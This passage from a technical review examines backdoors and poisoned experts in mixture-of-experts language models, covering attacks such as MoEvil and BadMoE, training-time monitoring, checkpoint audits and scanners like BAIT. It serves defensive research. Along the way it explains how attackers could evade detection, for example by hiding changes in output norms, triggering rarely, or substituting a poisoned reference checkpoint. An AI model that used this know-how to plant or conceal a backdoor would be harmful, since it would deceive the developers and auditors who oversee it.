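The repair that takes the least compute is safety training that updates only the assembled model's routers. Kim and colleagues found that this worked well against one poisoned expert, because the router can learn to send harmful requests to the safe ones. It largely failed when two or more of the four experts were poisoned. With two poisoned, the router could in principle have picked the two safe experts every time, but it evidently didn't learn to.

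Updating the experts as well, in the four layers most important to the attack, greatly reduced harmfulness even with two or three poisoned experts. This requires training 3,512 times as many parameters. Based on the Llama model's dimensions, that is an increase from about 340,000 to 1.2 billion, or an eighth of the mixture's parameters. This is a lot of training for a developer who chose this kind of assembly to avoid training large models, but far less than training an MoE from scratch.

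A developer can also use the attack's method for defence. Kim and colleagues used the MoEvil method to train the code expert on refusals, disguising them as code. Harmfulness fell from 79.42 to 29.81 under MoEvil and from 51.92 to 0.58 under fine-tuning on harmful answers, with little effect on capability. The test favoured the defender, who knew the attack, used the same set of harmful requests as the attacker and chose the speciality that had worked best for poisoning. Even with these advantages, the defended model gave harmful answers to 155 of the 520 requests under MoEvil.

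Results from Morrison and colleagues also suggest that a single expert can improve the safety of a whole mixture. Adding a safety expert to their four-expert model, which had no poisoned experts, raised its average safety score from 74.9 to 94.0. A shared expert might be a better place for safety training, because the router can't bypass it. *SEAL* (2026) trains only the shared experts for safety and leaves the router and routed experts unchanged, which lowers capability by about 1%. Its threat model includes malicious fine-tuning but not a poisoned contribution, and MoEvil's mixtures had no shared expert to train.

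A company could also filter the model's answers. These experiments used Llama Guard 3 to decide which answers were harmful, so a company that ran it on the same answers would have blocked every answer counted as harmful. Kim and colleagues recommend filters in addition to safety training, but warn that carefully written prompts can get past them.

### Federated training and shared adapters

In federated learning, many parties train copies of one model on their own data, and a server combines their changes. The organiser can't inspect the data here either. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) found that 8 malicious participants out of 80,000 could give a word-prediction model a backdoor that worked half the time. When malicious participants only poisoned their data and didn't manipulate the weights they sent back, it took 400 of them to get the same result. The model wasn't an MoE,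 but the fiftyfold difference shows how much an attacker gains by controlling weights as well as data.

Experiments on poisoned experts in decentralised MoEs are rare. In *When MoE Meets Blockchain*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2025) placed ten experts of a small image classifier on ten devices, three of which returned manipulated results. When the manipulation occurred during training, the router learned to use those three experts less. When it began only after training, the router was fixed and kept using them. Even a router that is still learning would probably keep using the MoEvil expert, because that expert does well on the training tasks.

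Zhu and colleagues' defence runs each expert on several devices and accepts the most common result, which raised accuracy under attack by at least 44%. This catches a device that misreports an expert's output, but it wouldn't catch an expert with poisoned weights, because every honest device would compute the same poisoned output.

Another possible defence is to reject contributions that differ too much from the rest. Parsaeefard, Etesami and Leon Garcia (2021), in *Robust Federated Learning by Mixture of Experts*, use router-style weighting to give participants less influence if their models differ from one trained on the server's own data. This method worked well on handwritten digits, but language experts are supposed to differ. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models with Mixture-of-Experts*, report that honest participants with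 different data already pull the same expert in conflicting directions. A filter for outliers could easily reject an honest specialist and accept a careful attacker.

People also share the extra weights that LoRA fine-tuning produces, known as adapters. In *LoRATK* (2024), a poisoned mathematics adapter kept its harmful behaviour after the researchers added it to a harmless code adapter. A survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), describes a version of this attack that changes only the feed-forward layers. That version cut a Qwen model's refusal rate from 98–99% to 9–10% and barely affected the model's skills. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that poisoned training data alone can reliably plant a backdoor in an adapter, so the contributor might not be malicious.

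A model made by adding adapters together is easier to attack than an MoE because it has no router, so every token passes through the poisoned weights. A mixture of adapters with a router would present an attacker with the same two obstacles as MoEvil's mixtures, but nobody seems to have published a study of poisoning one.

A router may offer little protection, however. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) tested a system that sends each whole prompt to one of eight complete models, two of them malicious. The router chose a malicious model for 82–93% of prompts, whereas random choice would give 25%.

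### What could screening catch?

MoEvil's poisoned model is easy to identify before assembly. On its own, it gave harmful answers to 96.54% of the test requests in the Llama version and 98.27% in the Qwen version, compared with 0% to 7.69% for the unpoisoned experts. If a developer sent each candidate 20 of these requests, the poisoned model would typically give 19 or 20 harmful answers, and the least safe unpoisoned model would give one or two.

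Kim and colleagues accept that such vetting could solve the problem, but object that many capable public models are unsafe even though nobody poisoned them. Developers who rejected them all would lose useful skills. That loss is real, but the test is still as useful, because an expert that is unsafe through neglect can also harm a mixture, as the results for ordinary fine-tuning on harmful answers show.

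A more careful attacker could try to make the contributed expert look safe on its own. Researchers have done this for model merging, which averages or adds the weights of several models to make one dense model. In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built models that behave safely alone but produce a badly unsafe model when merged. In *From Purity to Peril*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) created a backdoor from components that seem harmless separately, and they call for security checks throughout the merging process.

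These attacks don't transfer directly to an MoE, because it keeps the experts' weights separate. They could apply to the attention weights that Branch-Train-MiX averages, so a developer should repeat the safety tests on the assembled model.

A contributor could also plant an ordinary backdoor, which a safety test without the trigger would miss. For the backdoor to work, a router that doesn't exist yet would have to send the trigger to the poisoned expert. This might be quite easy in FlexOlmo, because each token uses half of the experts in every layer. If routing were random and independent between layers, the chance of a token missing a given expert in all 32 layers would be about 1 in 4 billion. Real routing is not random or independent between layers, but a contributor may well not need to search for a special trigger of the kind BadMoE uses.

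## What can a developer see by monitoring each expert during training?

A developer who trains an MoE can record which tokens each expert handles, where those tokens come from and how the expert's gradients behave. If most of the poisoned text is routed to one expert, averages over that expert's tokens could reveal it even when the overall loss looks normal. But nobody appears to have published a test of such monitoring against poisoning. Researchers have instead tested methods that look for suspicious training examples. Ordinary training also produces many of the same warning signs as poisoning.

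### What to log

| Signal | How to compute it for one expert | What poison might do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Expert usage | Share of the batch's tokens for which the expert is in the top k | Very little, unless the expert is rarely used |
| Router probability | Average of $p_i(x)$ over all tokens in the batch | Rise, if the router learns to prefer this expert for the poison |
| Gradient norm | Length of the gradient of the batch's loss with respect to the expert's weights | Jump while the poison is new |
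| Output norm | Average length of $E_i(x)$ over the tokens it handled | Grow on tokens that contain the trigger |
| Source mix | Share of its tokens from each dataset or website | Shift towards the poisoned source |
| Attributed loss | Average loss over the tokens it handled | Rise, if the poison is hard to predict |

An expert has no loss of its own. The model computes one loss per token after the last layer, and the attention parts, any shared experts and the chosen experts in every layer all contribute to it. If $\ell_t$ is the loss at token $t$, the attributed loss of expert $i$ is

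$$\bar{\ell}_i = \frac{\sum_t \mathbf{1}[\,i \in T(x_t)\,]\;\ell_t}{\sum_t \mathbf{1}[\,i \in T(x_t)\,]}$$

Suppose three tokens have losses of 2, 3 and 7 nats, and expert 5 handled the last two. Its attributed loss is their average, 5 nats, compared with 4 for all three tokens. Expert 5 may have caused the high loss or just received a difficult token. In OLMoE, each token's loss counts towards eight experts in each of 16 layers, so one difficult token raises the attributed loss of 128 experts.

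The alarm can also flag the wrong expert. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents had a trigger followed by random text. The expert that learns to recognise the trigger might process only the trigger's tokens, while other experts process the random text, where the losses are high. The alarm would still flag the right batch, which the developer could then search for the poisoned document.

### What developers report logging

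*Motif 3* (2026), Motif Technologies' report on a model with 384 routed experts in each of 51 MoE layers, describes this monitoring in detail. The company's engineers tracked token counts, the size of each expert's output weights and the similarity between experts' average outputs, and published rough alert levels.

| Measurement in each layer | Healthy | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens at the least-used expert, divided by the median | Above 0.7 | Below 0.3 |
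| Smallest output-weight norm, divided by the median | Above 0.8 | Below 0.5 |
| Highest similarity between two experts' average outputs | Below 0.5 | Above 0.8 |

These levels are meant to catch experts that stop working or become copies of each other. A poisoned expert would probably keep working normally and pass all three checks. The engineers also measured only the last portion of each batch they logged, so they could miss a poisoned document elsewhere in the batch.

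Other developers report similar monitoring. StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a separate server that logs every small portion of a batch to help find collapsed experts and exploding outputs. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) tracks MaxVio, which compares the busiest expert's load with an even share. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026), a study of smaller research runs, also records how closely the size of an expert's weight change follows the number of tokens it received. The stated aim in all these cases is stable or balanced training.

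A developer could log more without running short of storage. Motif 3 has 19,584 routed experts and trained on 12.5 trillion tokens in batches of up to 75 million, which is about 167,000 steps at the largest batch size. Six numbers per expert per step would take up about 80 gigabytes. Recording the source mix would take more engineering, because each token would have to carry a source label to the router.

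### How large would the signal be?

Suppose token losses are independent and have a standard deviation of 3 nats. The average over $N$ tokens then has a standard error, or typical random error, of $3/\sqrt{N}$. The batch from the dilution example has 1,000,000 clean tokens and 1,000 poisoned tokens, and each poisoned token has 4 nats of excess loss.

As before, $n$ and $M$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean tokens, $u$ is the expert's usage on clean text and $c$ is the fraction of the poison that reaches it. If $\delta$ is the excess loss and $\sigma$ the standard deviation, the expert's average shifts by this many standard errors:

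$$z = \frac{c\,n\,\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{c\,n + u\,M}}$$

The table assumes that all the poison reaches the expert ($c = 1$).

| Average taken over | Tokens | Standard error (nats) | Shift (nats) | Shift in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole batch | 1,001,000 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 1.3 |
| An average Mixtral expert | 251,000 | 0.006 | 0.016 | 2.7 |
| An average OLMoE expert | 126,000 | 0.008 | 0.03 | 3.8 |
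| An average Kimi K3 expert | about 19,000 | 0.022 | 0.21 | 9.7 |
| An expert with 0.3% usage | 4,000 | 0.047 | 1.0 | 21 |

A shift of 1.3 standard errors in the overall loss is too common to notice. A shift of 3.8 standard errors in one chosen expert would be striking, but a developer doesn't know which of OLMoE's 1,024 experts to watch.

An alarm threshold of 3.8 standard errors would produce about one false alarm every 12 steps, and the poisoned OLMoE expert would cross it only about half the time. A threshold of 5 would cut false alarms to about one every 3,400 steps, but would catch this expert only 11% of the time. The expert with 0.3% usage would cross either threshold almost every time.

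The advantage disappears if the poisoned tokens are spread across experts. If the router treats them like any other tokens, then $c = u$ and the average OLMoE expert's loss shifts by only 0.5 standard errors, less than the shift in the whole batch's loss. An expert's average loss is the more sensitive measure only if $c$ exceeds about $\sqrt{u}$, which in OLMoE requires one expert to receive more than 35% of the poisoned tokens.

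Large batches also weaken the signal. If the same 1,000 poisoned tokens were in a batch of 75 million, the loss would shift by about 1.1 standard errors for an average Motif 3 expert and 2.8 for an expert with 0.3% usage. Averaging over smaller portions of the batch would restore the signal, but it would also require more comparisons, which would produce more false alarms.

### Why the real signal would be weaker

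Token losses within a document are correlated, because whole documents tend to be easy or hard to predict. If an expert receives $m$ tokens from each document and their losses have correlation $\rho$, the standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$.

With a correlation of 0.02 and 60 tokens per document, the average OLMoE expert's shift falls from 3.8 to 2.5 standard errors. A specialised expert may receive much longer stretches of one document. At 1,000 tokens per document, the shift for the expert with 0.3% usage falls from 21 to 4.6 standard errors.

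The developer also has to know what is normal for each expert, which changes as the training data changes. Motif 3's training began with 19 datasets and expanded to 57, with their proportions adjusted step by step. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), a report on a small Hindi model, describes sudden jumps in training loss when the data mixture changed. An expert that handles legal text would show changes in usage and loss whenever the developer added more legal text.

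Routing can also change without any attack. In an ordinary baseline run in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026), the variation in load between experts rose from 2.0% of the mean to 6.5%, then fell to 1.6%. In Nemotron 3 Ultra, MaxVio in the first MoE layer rose from 4.8 to about 12 over 12 trillion tokens, while the median layer stayed near 1.2. But *Three Phases of Expert Routing* (2026) found that OLMoE's loads were nearly uniform throughout training.

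Sudden rises in loss often have causes other than bad data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which covers a family of open language models, flags a spike when the loss is more than 5 robust standard deviations above its recent level. Spikes continued late into training, and the overall gradient norm gave little warning of them. NVIDIA's engineers attributed one of Nemotron's two divergences to reduced numerical precision in the output layer and never determined the cause of the other.

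*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that replaying the same batches from different checkpoints did not reproduce the loss spikes. After an alarm, a developer could replay the same batch from another checkpoint. If an expert's attributed loss is high again, the data are a more likely cause than a temporary fault in training.

The poison may also stop looking unusual. If the planted response is a fixed sentence, the model soon learns to predict it, and the excess loss disappears. Random text stays visible for longer because the model cannot learn to predict it. If each token is drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000, the average loss can't fall below $\ln 50{,}000 \approx 10.8$ nats.

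Other poison may never have a high loss. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested data filters on poisoned examples that read like normal questions and answers on the topic. The filters were three text anomaly detectors and a language model that judged quality, and most configurations found no poisoned examples. The best had an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of poison found with the share of flagged examples that are poisoned. The filters did not use the training loss, but text that seems this ordinary probably has an ordinary loss too.

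### Do gradients give poison away?

Zhao and colleagues noticed a possible warning sign while developing BadSwitch. In the experts most sensitive to the trigger, gradients from triggered examples settled sooner than those from clean ones. The researchers suggest that experts learn the trigger easily because it is an obvious pattern.

This is far from a working detector. Besides using a 50% poisoning rate, the experiments fine-tuned on only 2,000 to 10,000 examples per task. Zhao and colleagues could also plot triggered and clean examples separately, whereas a developer sees only their combined gradient. The pattern might not be specific to poison, since a licence notice repeated on thousands of web pages could produce gradients that settle just as fast.

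A developer could instead compare gradients from different data sources within each expert, and investigate any source whose gradients settle unusually early. Nobody seems to have tried this. The developer would need to log the gradients directly, because some training methods make it hard to tell a gradient's size from the change in the weights. For example, Motif Technologies used an optimiser called Muon, which rescales each expert's update to a standard size.

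### Searching for the poisoned examples

Two methods from 2018 use a network's internal vectors to find poisoned training examples. Both train a classifier on the untrusted data, run the training examples through it, and examine the resulting vectors separately for each label. The network relies on the trigger to assign a poisoned example its label, so the example's vector should differ from those of clean examples with the same label.

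*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that reduces each example's vector from the last hidden layer to about ten numbers, then splits each label's examples into two groups. The method produces two groups even when there is no poison, so the defender must decide whether either group is suspicious.

The size of each group is one clue. Examples with a clean label usually split fairly evenly, and at worst 70 to 30, while poisoned examples tend to form a small group of their own. A more reliable check is to retrain the model without one group and see how the new model labels that group. It mostly gives clean examples the label they already have, and poisoned examples the label they had before the attacker changed it.

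Chen and colleagues' method identified poisoned handwritten digits with 99.97% accuracy when 10% of the data were poisoned, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw images. It also found every poisoned example in a set of film reviews in which 10% of the negative class was poisoned. Both tests used small classifiers and far more poison than a web-scale attacker would need.

Spectral signatures, from Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give each example a score. If $R(x_j)$ is an example's vector, $\bar{R}$ the average for its label and $v$ the direction in which the vectors vary most, the score is

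$$\tau_j = \big((R(x_j) - \bar{R}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

Suppose a label has two clean vectors at (0, 1), two at (0, −1) and a poisoned one at (5, 0). Their average is (1, 0), and they vary most along the horizontal axis. Each clean example scores 1 and the poisoned one scores 16. The defender removes the highest-scoring examples and retrains the model.

Tran and colleagues tested this on small photographs from CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per label. With 250 poisoned images, the backdoor worked on about 90% of triggered test images. Filtering and retraining often brought the misclassification rate to within 1% of an unpoisoned model's.

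### What followed

Later tests were less encouraging. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), spectral signatures found no poisoned images for most pairs of labels, even though the defender knew which label to examine. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) confirmed that poisoned and clean vectors separate in many attacks but showed that an attacker can prevent this.

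How well the spectral signature method works also depends on its settings. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) found in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* that the usual settings were not the best ones in two thirds of the attack scenarios they tried on models of computer code. In one scenario, the ASR stayed at 100% with the usual settings but fell to 4.29% with better ones. The share of poison removed also poorly predicted whether the backdoor survived retraining.

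Newer methods for language models examine gradients. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, a separate team from the one behind BadSwitch, compute the gradient of each training example at the model's output layer. They then measure how evenly the gradient spreads over its main directions. If $p_j$ is direction $j$'s share of the total strength and there are $k$ directions, the score is

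$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j \ln p_j$$

The score is 0 if all the strength is in one direction and 1 if it is spread equally across all directions. Poisoned examples tend to score higher, perhaps because they teach the model both its normal task and the link between trigger and response. With 10% of the data poisoned, the filter found every poisoned example in 16 tests on Llama-2-7B, a dense model, and the ASR after training was zero.

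The filter also removed many clean examples. On one question-answering dataset, its F1 scores of about 0.70 to 0.73 imply that it flagged 8% to 10% of the clean examples. That may be acceptable when 10% of the data is poisoned. If only 0.1% were poisoned and the filter flagged clean examples at the same rate, about 99% of the examples it removed would be clean.

Gradients can sometimes identify harmful data that look harmless. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) compared the gradients of fine-tuning examples with those of unsafe behaviour. The comparison linked insecure code in the training data to broader harmful behaviour, with an AUROC of up to 0.865. But the defender has to know what behaviour to look for, which is difficult with a backdoor that nobody has triggered.

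### Could these methods run on one expert's tokens?

A proof by Tran and colleagues gives a reason to try this. Their method can separate poisoned examples from clean ones if the distance between the two groups' averages is at least $\sigma_R\sqrt{6/\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share and $\sigma_R$ is an upper limit on each group's standard deviation in any direction. A larger poisoned share lowers the distance needed for this guarantee.

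For the proof to apply to the whole batch in the dilution example, the averages would have to be 77 standard deviations apart. The required distance is 27 standard deviations for the average OLMoE expert that receives all the poison, and about 5 for the expert with 0.3% usage. The method may also work at smaller distances, because the proof's condition is sufficient but not necessary.

A developer could collect the vectors that one expert receives or produces, score each token, and add up the scores for each document. The expert would take the place of the label in the 2018 methods. The developer could also apply the *GradSentry* score to the gradient of a single expert. Both ideas are untested.

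The main difficulty is that one expert's clean tokens can form natural groups. Chen and colleagues suggest that their method works because training does not push a classifier to separate different kinds of clean example with the same label. They merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, and the poison still stood out. But a language model has to distinguish patents from poems and code from prose to predict the next token. If an expert handles mostly ordinary prose and a few patents, the most unusual tokens it receives may well come from the patents.

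## Can an audit of a finished model find the poisoned expert?

An auditor of a finished model may want to know whether it contains a backdoor, which expert carries the backdoor, or whether a particular input contains the trigger. An auditor with a trusted reference checkpoint can easily find the experts that BadMoE altered, but has difficulty telling whether the alteration is malicious. Recognising a triggered input is harder still when such inputs are rare. Some scanners need no reference checkpoint and work well on certain backdoors in dense models, but the only one researchers have tried on BadMoE failed to detect it.

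### Comparing the model with a trusted copy

Wang and colleagues audited their own attack, BadMoE, on Mixtral's news-topic task, where it alters experts 6 and 7 in layer 12. Their auditor has the original checkpoint and measures how much the router's probabilities, the experts' usage, and the size of the experts' outputs have changed from it.

Benign fine-tuning also causes such differences, so the researchers fine-tuned a second model in the same way but without the poisoned examples. They set the alarm threshold so that 5% of this benign model's scores on 100 ordinary prompts exceeded it, and kept another 200 prompts for the test.

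| Difference from the trusted checkpoint | AUROC | Flagged in the backdoored model | Flagged in the benign model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router's probabilities | 0.427 | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| Expert usage | 0.494 | 7.5% | 9.0% |
| Expert output norm | 0.883 | 55.0% | 1.0% |
| All three combined | 0.729 | 13.0% | 8.5% |

An AUROC of 0.883 means that a randomly chosen score from the backdoored model is higher than a randomly chosen score from the benign one 88.3% of the time. The two routing measures did not help distinguish the models. Both models kept the original router weights, so their routing could change only because training had altered the attention modules. It changed about as much in the benign model as in the backdoored one. Combining these measures with the output norm made the audit worse than using the norm alone.

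The percentages are shares of prompts, so an auditor who ran all 200 would get about 110 alarms from the backdoored model and 2 from the benign one. The gap is large, but the test covers one model and one task, and other benign fine-tunes may change output norms more than the one tested.

The auditor also had an unrealistic advantage. The benign model used to set the threshold had the same training data and the same trainable experts as the backdoored one. Someone who downloads a checkpoint wouldn't normally know what data it was trained on or which experts were trainable, so they would have to guess what a benign version looks like.

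Locating the altered experts was much easier. Ranking experts by the change in their weights put the two altered ones at the top every time, and so did ranking them by the change in output norm. The weight result is expected, because BadMoE leaves Mixtral's other 254 experts unchanged. An attacker could make the weight ranking unreliable by training every expert, which gives a similar attack success rate.

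The size of a weight change does not show whether it is malicious. Across six settings, the median ratio of the attack's change to the benign change was 1.001, and the attack made the larger change in only three.

The direction of a change may be more informative. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) describes an audit called TRACE, which compares an unknown update with two sets of reference fine-tunes, one trained to comply with harmful requests and the other trained for harmless purposes. TRACE requires the suspect model's weights and a trusted base model, but the auditor doesn't have to run the suspect model. A backdoor that mislabels news stories might resemble neither set, so an auditor would probably need reference examples of backdoors too.

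*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that the trigger itself leaves a readable trace in the weights. Its example is a small model that gives correct answers until a trigger makes it agree with the user's mistakes. Nobody seems to have tried either method on a single poisoned expert.

### Why output size reveals more than usage

BadMoE freezes the router, so it has more freedom to change what an expert produces than how often that expert runs. In DeepSeek-MoE, for instance, the trigger raised expert 45's usage from 3.0% to 7.6% while raising its average output size from 0.30 to 4.57.

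That average includes ordinary tokens. If their routing and outputs stayed the same, the additional tokens must have had an average output size of about

$$\frac{7.56 \times 4.566 - 2.98 \times 0.295}{7.56 - 2.98} \approx 7.3$$

which is 25 times the expert's normal output. A usage of 7.6% is unremarkable in a layer where the average is 9.4%, but an output 25 times the normal size should stand out.

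These figures compare triggered and ordinary prompts in the same backdoored model, but the checkpoint audit compares two models, so the figures don't directly explain the audit's AUROC of 0.883. A plausible link is that the weight changes that cause the large response to the trigger also slightly change the expert's response to ordinary text.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether expert usage alone could expose the attack. They ran 800 film reviews through their backdoored models with the trigger in every review, the most favourable case for an auditor. The target experts were still used less than the median expert in their layer.

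This happens because the attack starts with rarely used experts and its trigger is only two tokens long. Even OLMoE's expert 7, whose usage quadrupled on triggered chat prompts, stayed below the layer's average. An auditor looking for unusually busy experts would miss it, and one looking for idle experts would get many false leads.

Output norm measures a vector's length but not its direction, so it can miss changes caused by poisoning. If poisoning turned an output of (1, 0) into (−1, 0), the norm would stay at 1. An attacker who knew about the audit could exploit this by penalising unusual norms during training. Comparing the output vectors themselves with those of the reference checkpoint would detect changes in direction, though benign fine-tuning causes such changes too.

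Backdoors from poisoned pretraining data may not look unusual. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studied models whose developers had deliberately included harmless triggers in the pretraining data. It suggests that these backdoors work through components the model normally uses. If so, audits that look for abnormal internal activity could miss them. BadMoE's large outputs may therefore be a poor guide to the traces left by an attacker who controls only the data.

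### Flagging triggered inputs

In a separate test, Wang and colleagues tried to distinguish triggered prompts from ordinary ones within the backdoored model. The combined score had an AUROC of only 0.576. It flagged 9% of triggered prompts and 5% of ordinary ones.

Output norm alone might do better, since adding the routing measures weakened the checkpoint audit. A monitor could also record each expert's largest output for any single token, so that the rest of the prompt doesn't hide the trigger's effect. The jump in DeepSeek-MoE suggests this is worth trying, but there is no published test of it on BadMoE.

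Even a much better detector would struggle if the attacker rarely used the trigger. Let $r$ be the share of inputs that contain it, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{r\,d}{r\,d + (1-r)\,f}$$

Suppose one input in 10,000 contains the trigger and the service receives a million inputs. The detector catches 9 of the 100 triggered inputs and flags 49,995 of the 999,900 ordinary ones, so only about one alarm in 5,600 comes from a triggered input.

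A higher detection rate doesn't solve this. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a method that catches 99.3% of triggered inputs, also with 5% false alarms. The method is for models that write by filling in masked words, but at the same rates on this traffic, only about one alarm in 500 would be real. With a 9% detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 20 ordinary inputs to about one in 111,000 for half of the alarms to be real.

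Some papers report detectors that perfectly separate inputs that trigger a backdoor from ordinary ones. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports this even for a language model trained to hide its backdoor from detectors that examine internal vectors. But an operator would need to run a detector on about 300,000 ordinary inputs without a false alarm to be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is below one in 100,000.

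Examining many inputs together can help. In backdoored Mixtral, the internal vectors of triggered and ordinary chat prompts separate at layer 13, just after the poisoned layer, and stay separate in later layers. Wang and colleagues tried to find the triggered inputs in a stream by clustering such vectors. Their method was reliable when at least 10% of the inputs contained the trigger, but ineffective at 1% to 5%. An attacker could put the trigger in only one input in 10,000, which is a thousandth of that 10% rate.

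### A more conspicuous attack

Load Hijack should be easier to see while someone is using the trigger, because it sends most of a prompt's tokens to experts on one GPU. Zhang and colleagues tested a monitor that counts how many expert assignments each GPU receives over groups of 24 prompts. If $K$ is the number of GPUs and $s_r$ is GPU $r$'s share of the assignments, the skew is

$$\text{skew} = K \max_r s_r$$

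With four GPUs, this ratio is 1 if the load is even and 4 if one GPU receives all the assignments. The alarm threshold was 1.3, which corresponds to one GPU receiving 32.5% of them.

| Share of prompts with the trigger | Skew | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.04 | No |
| 10% | 1.21 | No |
| 30% | 1.80 | Yes |
| 100% | 3.78 | Yes |

The monitor also raised the alarm when 20% of prompts contained the trigger. Based on the target experts' shares of triggered and ordinary text, the skew should cross the threshold when about 13% of prompts contain the trigger, or roughly 3 prompts in a group of 24.

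An operator could probably catch rarer use of the trigger by checking each prompt separately. A single triggered prompt sends nearly all its assignments to one GPU, but averaging it with 23 ordinary prompts hides this. Checking this often would also produce more false alarms, because routing is naturally less even for short prompts.

Monitoring expert load can't reveal Load Hijack before someone uses the trigger. Comparing the router weights with a reference checkpoint could, but legitimate fine-tuning can also change those weights.

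*Capacity Overflow*, the study of vision MoEs, found that small-batch audits can also miss backdoors that appear under deployment load.

### Can the auditor trust the reference?

Any comparison with a reference checkpoint depends on that checkpoint being clean. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) examined this problem in an audit for models edited to stop them refusing requests. An auditor might mistakenly use the pretrained base model as the reference instead of the original chat model. With an edited Qwen3 chat model, this mistake lowered the main weight signal from 1.0 to 0.77, but the audit still detected the edit.

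The audit missed the edits in both checkpoints tested when the supposedly clean reference was another edited model. It also misses them when a model is compared with itself, because there is no difference to find.

The same trick would defeat a weight comparison meant to detect BadMoE. If an uploader supplied a poisoned checkpoint as the "original", the poisoned experts in the two files would match. The auditor should get the reference, or at least a signed checksum of it, from the original publisher. A signed checksum can only prove that a copy is authentic, so the publisher's model could still be poisoned.

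If poison entered the data during pretraining, there may be no clean version of the model. A developer could compare the finished model with a checkpoint from before the poisoning, but ordinary training would have changed every expert since then.

### BAIT and the search for a planted response

A scanner that needs no reference checkpoint avoids these problems. *BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, describes one that searches for the attacker's planted response rather than for the trigger. For each token in the model's vocabulary, the scanner adds that token to 20 ordinary prompts as the start of the reply and checks how the model continues.

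Suppose an attacker has trained a model to reply "Bananas are blue" whenever the trigger appears. If the scanner starts a reply with "Bananas", a clean model will continue differently for different prompts. The backdoored model may continue with "are" and "blue" every time, even without the trigger. If the average probabilities of those two words are 0.96 and 0.98, their mean, called the Q-score, is 0.97. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), BAIT treats a model as backdoored if its Q-score is above 0.9.

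This works because the attacker's response appears only in poisoned examples. No training example without the trigger has a reply that starts with "Bananas" and continues differently, so nothing in training teaches the model to make the rest of the reply depend on the trigger. Shen and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.98 across 153 language models, compared with 0.61 for five methods that search for triggers.

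Wang and colleagues ran BAIT on BadMoE and on clean fine-tuned versions of the same models. Every backdoored model scored below 0.9.

| Task | Mixtral, clean | Mixtral, BadMoE | OLMoE, clean | OLMoE, BadMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 0.792 | 0.829 | 0.840 | 0.811 |
| News topics | 0.760 | 0.794 | 0.787 | 0.750 |
| Insulting replies | 0.714 | 0.797 | 0.863 | 0.775 |

Lowering the threshold wouldn't help. A threshold of 0.793 would separate the backdoored Mixtral models from the clean ones, but only by 0.001 on each side. In OLMoE, the clean model scored higher than the backdoored one on every task.

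Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to BadMoE's reliance on a trigger. That can't be the whole explanation, because BAIT often detects other backdoors that need a trigger.

The two classification tasks were a poor match for BAIT because the attacker's response is a one-word label that is also the correct answer to many clean examples. The insult should have been easier to find because it is a fixed phrase, but it begins with two very common words. Those words continue in many ways in the ordinary replies the model was trained on, so the scanner may follow a different continuation and miss the insult.

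The poisoned experts may also contribute, because without the trigger they might not receive a vector that makes them help complete the insult. Running BAIT on a fixed-trigger backdoor in the same models would show whether BadMoE is unusually hard to find, but the published comparison includes only BadMoE and clean models.

BAIT has also missed backdoors triggered by the length of the prompt. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), it either found no planted response or returned an unrelated phrase, although it raised no false alarms on clean models.

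### Scanners that recover the trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft, is the most complete recent test of a scanner that works without a reference checkpoint. The scanner relies on a model's tendency to memorise its poisoned training examples. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and generates text under 510 different sampling settings. The output often includes poisoned examples with the trigger intact.

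The scanner then collects fragments that recur in this output and tests each as a possible trigger. It looks for fragments that make the model's next words unusually predictable and very different from its normal reply. It also checks attention, because the other tokens in the prompt tend to attend only weakly to a real trigger. Finally, the scanner adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts to see whether any changes the model's behaviour.

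The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produce a fixed response and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The scanner also found five of six backdoors that make a model write insecure code, a harder test because the planted behaviour isn't a fixed phrase.

On three model families with results for both scanners, it did better than BAIT:

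| Model | BAIT | Microsoft scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 42.8% | 66.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92.3% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.9% | 83.3% |

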